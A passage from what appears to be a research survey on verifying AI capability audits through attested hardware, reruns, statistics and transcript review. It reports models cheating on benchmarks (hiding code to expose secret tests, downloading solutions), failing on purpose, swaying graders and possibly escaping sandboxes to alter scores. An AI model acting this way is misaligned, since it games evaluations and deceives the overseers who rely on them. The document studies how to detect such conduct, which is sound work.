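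Despite progress since then, the method is still impractical for large models. Peng and colleagues reviewed 27 studies published up to August 2025 and still named the heavy computing resources that proving requires as a main obstacle. In April 2026, Bicakci judged proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider the method unready for production use with the largest models.

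South and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less computation, in which the developer proves only the answers that somebody challenges. The developer must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it will have to prove. If it had invented 5% of them, 50 random challenges would include at least one invented answer about 92% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁰ is roughly 0.08.

### Attested grant evaluation

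Bicakci's proposal concerns public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. Bicakci would have an enclave sign a bundle for each application, containing:

- hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that the model received;
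- a hash of the complete input, including the instructions and the rubric;
- the measurement of the model, rubric and software, with the hardware's attestation;
- a timestamp;
- the model's full output and its hash.

An appeals board can compare the measurement with a list of approved versions that the agency published in advance. It can also read the scores and the written justification in the bundle, which is an advantage over seeing only an aggregate result.

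AI auditors could use the same design for a model that grades transcripts, with the transcript in place of the application. In the invented audit, it would show which grader and rubric had produced each of the 88 failures, and what reasons the grader had given. A model under examination may write something intended to sway its grader, just as an applicant may hide instructions to the model in white text. Bicakci's software removes hidden text and records anything suspicious, though he accepts that it won't catch every trick. This cleaning happens outside the enclave, so an appeals board would have to repeat it to check that the agency hadn't removed something important.

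Bicakci works at Istanbul Technical University and the security company Securify. He reports no prototype and names no agency that plans to adopt the design. He acknowledges that an agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved versions, and he would prefer an independent body to keep it.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for hardware-attested records of what an AI agent ran. OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave technology, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it.

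The record format in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) has fields for the model and a hash of its weights, the hardware and its measurement, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, and a verifier's assessment. For the agent's tool calls, it stores only a hash and a count. These can expose later changes to the tool log, but a reader who has only the record cannot tell what the agent did with its tools.

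In Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, made the more ambitious claim that wide adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". That proof would require someone to keep the full tool log as well as the record.

There is little sign that anyone uses TRACE to audit AI models. The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this figure may include automated downloads and doesn't show how many organisations use the software. The announcement names no adopter and does not mention using TRACE to evaluate models. The format was still a developer preview in June, and its developers warned that they might make incompatible changes. An auditor could borrow some of its fields, but would need to add the test, the grades and the transcripts.

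### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for evidence, described earlier, runs from 0 for an agent's own account to 3 for records from attested software. Witnessed logs stop at grade 2 because they can't reveal whether the provider made up a record before committing to it. Even grade 3 fails against someone who has broken into the enclave or can forge the hardware's attestations.

The evidence for a verdict gets the lowest grade of any record the verdict depends on. In the invented audit, 100 attested runs would have grade 3. But if the only evidence that the developer released the model that was tested was an email from the developer, the evidence as a whole would have grade 0. The final stage of *Attestable Audits* can provide stronger evidence of which model was released, if the developer also serves the public from an enclave.

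Ghanem and Al-Bander place *Attestable Audits* at grade 3 for a single evaluation run. To extend this protection to agents that use tools, they propose that the agent's enclave hold a signing key tied to its attestation, sign every tool call, and send the signed calls to a witnessed log. A signature would show which call the attested agent made, but an outside machine could still return a false answer. So if the agent is attacking a target computer, the target should also run attested software, or at least keep its own records.

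### What the reader still has to trust

Enclaves reduce the need to trust the developer but require readers to trust the hardware maker. Anyone who could use the maker's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for an evaluation that never happened. In the prototype, Amazon supplied the enclave hardware and ran the cloud service, so readers had to trust it in both roles.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to defeat every type to fool a reader who required all of them. But this also weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one type could expose the model and the test.

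Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory. Others have the host machine interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, or trick the processor into treating two memory addresses as one. Makers can fix many of these flaws after researchers report them. The attestation identifies the firmware and software in use, so a reader can reject results from versions with known flaws. An audit record should therefore contain the full attestation, not just a note that it was valid, because someone may discover a relevant flaw years later.

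Attestation also mostly covers the enclave's state at startup. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, continuous attestation of running software "remains largely undefined". This matters for tests of hacking ability because the model being tested may be unusually good at escaping sandboxes. A model that escaped during the test might change its own score before the hardware signed it, and the startup measurement would still match. Running the model and the grader in separate enclaves would make such tampering harder.

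Finally, secure hardware can produce a valid attestation for a badly chosen test. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this "well-attested irrelevance". An attested MMLU score reveals almost nothing about whether a model can break into computers. The attestation is also valid when a model fails on purpose. Impossible tasks cause a similar problem. If 40 of the 100 tasks in the invented audit were impossible, as some of ExploitGym's were, the model would have succeeded on 12 of the 60 possible tasks, which is exactly 20%, but the enclave would still sign a result of 12 out of 100.

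## Running the evaluation again

Someone who doubts a verdict can run the evaluation again and compare the results. Two runs of the same evaluation rarely agree exactly, even when both are done honestly, so the person comparing them has to decide beforehand how closely the results must match to support the verdict.

### Three levels of repetition

At the strictest level of reproduction, the rerun produces the same transcripts, token for token. At a looser level, the transcripts differ, but the success rates differ by no more than chance would explain. At the broadest level, another team reaches the same conclusion with its own harness and perhaps its own tasks.

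Confirming a claim about a particular run requires a rerun with identical outputs. If a regulator suspects that a developer fabricated a transcript, a similar score from a new run proves little, because a forger would have picked a plausible score. Confirming a verdict about a rate, such as the 12% in the invented audit, requires only matching scores. A verdict that a model cannot yet help an amateur build a weapon covers any software the amateur might use, so it should hold when the harness changes. A positive finding can stand even if reruns fail to reproduce it, because if a model has genuinely broken into a system once, later failures show only that it is unreliable.

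The harness can matter more than anything else in the setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times each. At its recommended temperature, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal harness and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. An auditor with a threshold of 50% would have reached opposite verdicts depending on the harness. When testing whether a model is dangerous, the higher figure matters more, since anyone who wants to misuse the model can choose the better harness.

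A conclusion can also hold when scores differ between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last every time.

### What to archive for a rerun

The complete audit record described earlier already contains every prompt, the harness code, an image of each task's environment, the token limit and a hash of the model's weights. Instructions for building the images are no substitute for the images, because they may fetch newer software next time. For a rerun, the auditor should also keep, or get the developer to keep:

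- the weights themselves, for a stated period;
- the other sampling settings, including the temperature, the random seed and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens;
- the exact versions of the libraries that the harness uses;
- copies of what external services returned, such as web pages and software downloads;
- the grader model, with its own version and settings;
- for identical outputs, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the version of the software that ran the model, and the batch size.

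External services are the hardest to preserve. An auditor can record a website's responses and replay them, but an agent that takes a different route in the rerun will request pages that nobody saved.

The archive should also include rules that seem minor. When Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, they let the agent submit unlimited answers. Repeating the test with one submission per task might give the same model a lower score.

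### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A language model scores every possible next token, and the temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. In practice, the same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and the answer should stay the same.

The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, each addition gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs make similar errors when they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work.

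That division depends on traffic, because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab that names this varying load as the primary reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. The effect on each score is tiny, but when two tokens almost tie, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because a seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

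The problem is worse in many large models that contain sections called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, and therefore which calculations the model performs.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. The lab then replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that all 1,000 answers were then identical.

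To measure the effect of number formats, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, gave a small model the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points. The choice changed 320 times in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 times in a more precise 16-bit format, and never in 32-bit. These rare changes add up over a long answer. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Training the model to choose more decisively cut this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

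They also found that their model was perfectly consistent on texts of 512 tokens, but not on texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. An auditor who tested only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is always consistent.

Eliminating the variation slows the model down. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and computation. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of output speed for Llama 3 models in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it rechecks only the near-ties, which were 15% to 19% of steps for two models. Even half speed would be tolerable for an audit of 100 runs. The bigger problem is that an auditor who reaches the model over the internet can't turn on such a mode on the developer's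 servers.

### Checking outputs despite the variation

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary software usually repeats its calculations exactly if the second run uses the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, batch size, and method of dividing the model among GPUs. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect. The exception was a routine, used for some compressed models, that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

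Most of these conditions stay the same throughout an audit, but the batch size changes, so the developer would have to log it at each step. This adds only one whole number per step to the log, and without that number a developer can blame rounding for any mismatch.

Hardware is a harder condition to meet because different GPUs can round the same sum differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a sum that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's account of its own system, reports that outputs always matched on GPUs of the same design and never matched between an A100 and an H100. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, so a verifier might not need the original hardware. The complete demonstration covers a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models auditors worry about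 most.

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and look for large ones. Their method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The developer generates an answer with an agreed random seed and saves it.
2. A verifier who has the weights feeds the prompt and the whole answer into the model at once. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
3. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen with that seed, *v*, and compares it with the developer's token, *d*.
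4. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

The difference at each position is

δ = (ℓ(*v*) + *T*·*g*(*v*)) − (ℓ(*d*) + *T*·*g*(*d*)),

where ℓ is the model's score for a token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number that the seed assigns to that token. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. A near-tie gives a small δ, and a token that the declared model would hardly have chosen gives a large one.

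More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether the developer had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard method couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from several types of GPU.

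The 100 transcripts of the hypothetical audit would contain far more than 5,000 tokens, so a regulator with the weights could check that they came from the declared model without repeating any tasks. But this check assumes the tool outputs are true, so it would miss false ones. It also requires the weights, so an outsider would depend on the developer unless the check ran in an enclave.

### How much agents' scores vary

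Agent runs vary more than single answers do, because each small difference changes the next command, the tool's response and everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. For each combination of model, harness and temperature, the best of ten scores exceeded the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

One of those combinations, Qwen3-32B with the more elaborate harness, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% across runs at temperature zero. An auditor who ran the test once and used a 20% threshold could have found the model above or below it.

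Temperature zero can also understate what a model can do. With the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. An auditor who chose zero to make the audit easier to repeat would have recorded a success rate about a third lower.

Scores vary less between runs when most tasks are well within or well beyond an agent's ability. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. It averaged about 91%, and 48 tasks got the same score every time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, selected as a mid-range model, five times on 32 programming scenarios, and half of the scenarios had a mix of passes and failures. A danger test matters most when a model is approaching the threshold, so auditors should expect scores to vary more like GLM-5.1's than GPT-6 Astra's.

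Rerunning only an audit's failures, or only its successes, can give a misleading result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models and found that recorded successes tended to score lower the second time and recorded failures higher, though the changes almost cancelled out overall. A sceptic who reran only the 88 failures in the invented audit would probably find some successes even if the reported 12% success rate was right, so they would need to rerun the original 12 successes as well.

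The auditor must also say whether the threshold applies to one attempt or to several. With the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts. The second number is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying without being caught.

### Comparing 12 successes with 19

Suppose a second team reruns the invented audit and counts 19 successes in 100 instead of 12. The usual test for two proportions divides the gap by the variation that chance would produce:

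*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is 0.12, *p*₂ is 0.19, *p* is their average, 0.155, and *n* is 100, so *z* is 0.07 / 0.051, or about 1.4. If the true rate were the same in both runs, a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time, so the rerun doesn't show that the first result was wrong. With 120 and 190 successes in 1,000 tasks each, *z* would be about 4.3, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

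The rerun does not confirm the first result either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 17. If the auditor counts all 200 runs together, the rate is 15.5%, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is 21.2%. The plan required the upper end to be below 20%, so the combined evidence no longer supports "below threshold", although nobody has shown an error in the first run. The plan should therefore include reruns in its limit on the number of runs and set a rule for combining the results.

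The *z* test assumes that all 200 runs are independent. They are not if both teams use the same 100 tasks, because the system will probably pass an easy task both times and fail a hard one both times. The formula then usually overestimates how much the two teams' results would differ by chance, since it counts differences in difficulty that affect both runs of a task equally.

McNemar's test avoids this by comparing the results task by task. Tasks with the same result in both runs reveal nothing about a change, so the test ignores them. If *b* tasks succeeded only in the original and *c* only in the rerun, the statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it, is

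χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

When few tasks changed, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, treats each changed task as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that 11 tasks succeeded in both runs, one only in the original and eight only in the rerun, which gives the totals of 12 and 19. Nine tosses would split eight to one or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so something has probably changed. If instead four tasks succeeded in both runs, eight only in the original and 15 only in the rerun, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. A second team therefore needs the original result for each task as well as the total.

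Pairing also reduces the number of tasks required. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test. In the invented audit, an unpaired comparison would need a little over 400 tasks per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 12% to 19%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before the evaluation and running each task several times.

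McNemar's test still assumes that the tasks are independent, which would be false if 20 of them involved attacking the same program. A significant result also doesn't show what changed, which could be the model, the harness, the grader or a website that the agent relied on.

### What prevents a rerun

The simplest obstacle to rerunning an evaluation is that the model may no longer be available, like the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The service may also change while the model's name stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI in which some companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model had only a 61% to 72% match with the reference version on a rough measure of tool use. They also cite a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded the company's models for weeks before anyone found it.

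An auditor without the weights can prepare for later changes to the service by saving a large sample of the model's answers to fixed prompts during the audit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a statistical test by Gao and others that compares two such samples and needs only the answers. The test could show that the service had changed since the audit, but it might miss subtle changes, and it couldn't restore the old model. A lasting solution is for the developer, or a custodian that both sides trust, to store the weights.

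Sharing private tasks with a second team increases the risk that they leak. The second team can instead write new tasks of the same kind, but if its score differs from the original, the difference may come from the new tasks.

Cost is often a weaker excuse for not rerunning an evaluation. The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 430,000 per run. At three dollars per million tokens, 100 such runs would cost about $130. The Cybench evaluation by Dubois and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of 400 runs, so repeating it at the same price could cost up to $3,000. Those are small sums for a developer or a regulator, though tasks that take an agent days would cost much more.

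A model that recognises a test is harder to handle, because a faithful rerun repeats the conditions that let the model recognise it. If the model failed on purpose the first time, it will probably do so again, and the two scores will agree although both are wrong. A rerun will probably repeat refusals too. In their Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores and found that the agent had declined important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Another team would have to change the harness, disguise the tasks or use a version of the model without safeguards to find out whether the agent could have succeeded.

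### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Developers and auditors usually argue about access to the model, meaning whether the auditor sees only its answers or also its internal calculations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied the size of the probes, how much of the model each probe could see, and how many of the model's responses it had.

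For the first, Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Larger probes and more responses each reduced the average error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They explain that this kind of unfairness is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it.

The probes also had to detect when a developer answered the auditor's question with the classifier's response to a different input. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Its accuracy rose when it was given the raw score behind each prediction, and rose again when it had access to the classifier's internal layers.

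The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a probe gave a lie a higher suspicion score than an honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the probes averaged 0.90. Adding access to the internal layer closest to the output raised this to 0.98, and with that layer but only 100 transcripts, the probes reached 0.92. Access to deeper layers added little. But on kinds of lies missing from their training data, even the probes with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67.

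Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit, and that a developer might offer more of one in place of another. This is plausible, but there is limited evidence for how much of one can replace another. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers, and none of the three tested for dangerous capabilities. A better auditing method might also need less of all three resources. The experiments used "compute" to mean the size of the probe, so the results don't show how much computing power a rerun requires.

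If the pattern holds for larger systems, someone rechecking the 12% success rate in the invented audit should first ask for more runs, because that rate, like the fairness measure, depends only on outputs. Someone who suspects that the developer swapped the model during the audit should ask for access to the model's internals.

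## Reviewing the transcripts again

Reviewers need only the stored record, so they can work even after the developer has retired the model. They can also catch mistakes that a faithful rerun would repeat. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 6,390 transcripts in which Wynne and Ududec of UK AISI found that a model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers. A grader that only compares answers would count each of those refusals as a wrong answer.

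### A procedure for reviewing a verdict

Someone who wants to review the invented audit, with its 12 successes and 88 failures, could proceed as follows:

1. A person outside the review team removes the grades, the graders' comments and the final report from the files.
2. The same person draws a random sample of transcripts, adds every borderline case, and mixes the two together.
3. At least two reviewers grade each transcript separately, using the original rubric.
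4. The team compares the new grades with one another and with the original ones, and calculates how well they agree.
5. The reviewers grade the same transcripts again under other rubrics that a reasonable auditor could have chosen.
6. The team traces each disagreement to its cause and logs both grades and the reason for the difference.

The first step matters because reviewers who know that a run failed may read the transcript as an explanation of the failure. When Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in the airline benchmark, they gave AI judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the correct answer, but withheld the original result. The researchers then checked each question by hand. Perfect blinding is rarely possible, since a transcript often shows whether a break-in worked.

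To find borderline cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at scores near the pass mark, tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and runs that hit a tool error or came close to a limit. They also recommend reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. In the invented audit, the failures that ran out of budget deserve the most attention, since the agent may have been about to succeed.

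Simple agreement can be misleading when most runs fail. Two reviewers who each passed 12 of the 100 runs at random would still agree on about 79 of them, because 0.12² + 0.88² is 0.79. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the reviewers agree on 94 runs, κ is about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Both reviewers could also count 12 successes but agree on only nine of them, so the team should compare individual grades as well as totals.

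Reviewers can disagree for three reasons. They may have seen different evidence, for example because the original grader never received the agent's last file. They may have applied different rules, such as whether a success after the time limit counts. Or they may have applied the same rule to the same evidence and still judged the case differently. Mohl and colleagues give an example from CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6 forged a login cookie with a secret key it apparently remembered from training. Their rubric covered leaked answers, but neither the human grader nor the two AI readers could decide whether remembering a public fact was a leak. More evidence would not have helped, so a review should report a case like this as unresolved.

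### How many transcripts to read

Suppose that a share *p* of the transcripts contains a fault, and that a reviewer who reads a faulty transcript recognises the fault with probability *s*. If the reviewer reads *n* transcripts chosen at random from a large set, the chance of catching at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

In the Hugging Face investigation, at least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results. At that rate, a reviewer who recognises every case needs to read 42 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching one. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read 85. The numbers are lower for a small set. If exactly seven of 100 transcripts contain falsified results, a reviewer who recognises every case needs to read 34 for the same chance.

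Mohl and colleagues did a similar calculation for a fault rate of 5%, assuming that people recognise 80% of faults and AI readers 50%. They concluded that a human reviewer could rule out this rate after finding no faults in about 75 transcripts, and an AI reader after about 120. The formula above gives 74 and 119.

A review that finds no faults may have missed some. The reviewer who recognises half the faults and reads 85 transcripts would find none about 43% of the time if 2% of transcripts were faulty. Whether this matters depends on how close the verdict was. Overturning the invented audit's verdict would take eight wrong grades, and a perfect reviewer who read 27 of the 88 failures would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong grade, though it makes more sense to read all 88. If an audit of 10,000 runs had ended at 19.9%, only ten wrong grades would raise it to 20%, and the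 reviewer would have to read about 2,100 failures for the same chance.

The hardest number to know is *s*. The review team could estimate it by planting transcripts with known faults among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement requires about 100 confirmed faults. If 10% of transcripts are faulty, people would have to screen about 1,000 to collect that many.

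Adding borderline cases also distorts any estimate of the overall error rate, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, and the reviewers read all 100 borderline ones and a random 90 of the other 900. They find ten wrong grades in the first group and two in the second. Each transcript in the random sample represents ten, so the estimate is 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 wrong grades, or 3%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 12 wrong grades out of 190, or about 6.3%.

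### When the rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR reported time horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The three figures differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited. For instance, in its intermediate submissions for some runs, the model hid code that would reveal the task's secret tests.

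Each way of scoring these runs requires an assumption. Counting them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that the shortcut was as good as a solution. Discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are representative, but this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the 11.3-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.

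A reviewer with every transcript could reproduce all three figures but still could not check METR's conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the audit record has to include those scores too.

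Reviewers can avoid some of these disputes by using a rubric that separates whether a success was earned from whether the model knowingly cheated. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) did this for 3,810 passing runs in 29 combinations of model and benchmark. It labelled a run as a hack only if the transcript directly showed a specific way around the evaluation, a link between it and the grade, and a knowing choice by the agent, unless the act was deceptive in itself. Other unearned passes got a separate label. An agent that finds the answer in a file by accident may not have meant to cheat, but its pass is as poor a measure of ability as a hack.

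That analysis covered only passes and treated them as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against them. Reviewers of a "below threshold" verdict should check whether anything other than a lack of ability could explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend first checking how often a problem occurs among passes and among failures. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it can't have inflated the score much.

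### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Reviews have also changed what people conclude from entire benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software bug, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI selected these tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

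The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI had picked difficult tasks, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% of its 500.

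Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The same faulty task could therefore make one model look worse than it was and another look better.

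OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had examined SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and marked 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own judgement from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

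The researcher and AI agents judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

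The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, as the lower count implies, these models must have passed some broken ones. Loose tests would explain part of this, and knowledge of the solutions from training could explain more. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores because its own models compete on them. It published both counts, but an outside team would need the engineers' individual judgements to check them.

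In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing the best agent, but an audit verdict compares a score with a fixed threshold, so a change in the score can change the verdict. A rise of 12 points would take the invented audit from 12% to 24%.

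### Cheating in published results

Outsiders can also overturn results when they have access to the underlying evidence. Liu corrected the HAL rankings using only published files. Terminal-Bench, which also runs a public ranking, credits its community with finding several cases of cheating. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had given its agent the test files, which the company said was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both from the ranking. A third agent, ForgeCode, began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

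Terminal-Bench does not explain how people found each case. A transcript of the agent's commands would show a downloaded solution, but might not show one that the company had hidden in the agent's program. Reviewers therefore need the agent software as well as the transcripts. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run and plans to have an AI judge read them all. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and Terminal-Bench has promised to publish the judge so they can test their runs first.

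Some reviews uphold the original result. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, knew that agents could find solutions to several benchmarks in the stored history of the projects they were working on. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed that history before testing its own models. It then used an AI judge and a manual review to check the runs for cheating, and found no significant amount. Removing the history gives outsiders some reason to believe this finding, but Poolside was reviewing its own scores.

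### How well AI reviewers find faults

Mohl and colleagues note that a single task can use between 100 million and a billion tokens, far more than a person can read. Reviewers therefore use AI readers, often called scanners, to search each transcript for a particular kind of fault. To measure the scanners' accuracy, Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four faults in transcripts from five benchmarks and compared the results with 742 human grades. Sensitivity is the share of faulty transcripts that the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it did not flag.

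| Fault | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get the answer without doing the task | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear format for the answer | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Agent could succeed by guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

These figures are rough because confirmed faults were rare. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 17% runs from 0% to 46%. The human graders could also see the scanners' findings, which may have drawn their grades closer together. The figures omit any fault that both the people and the scanners missed.

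The scanners found real problems. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, one task told the agent to run three programs and read the labels off the final graph. The agent opened the program that draws the graph and copied the labels from its code. The scanner flagged this as undermining the test, and a human grader agreed.

Many false alarms happened because the scanners lacked context. They reported missing software in CORE-Bench as a broken tool, although installing the software is part of the task. They also flagged almost every CVE-Bench run for reaching hidden information, which a hacking task requires. Auditors who use scanners to review a test of hacking ability should expect the same problem and give the scanners a full description of what the task allows.

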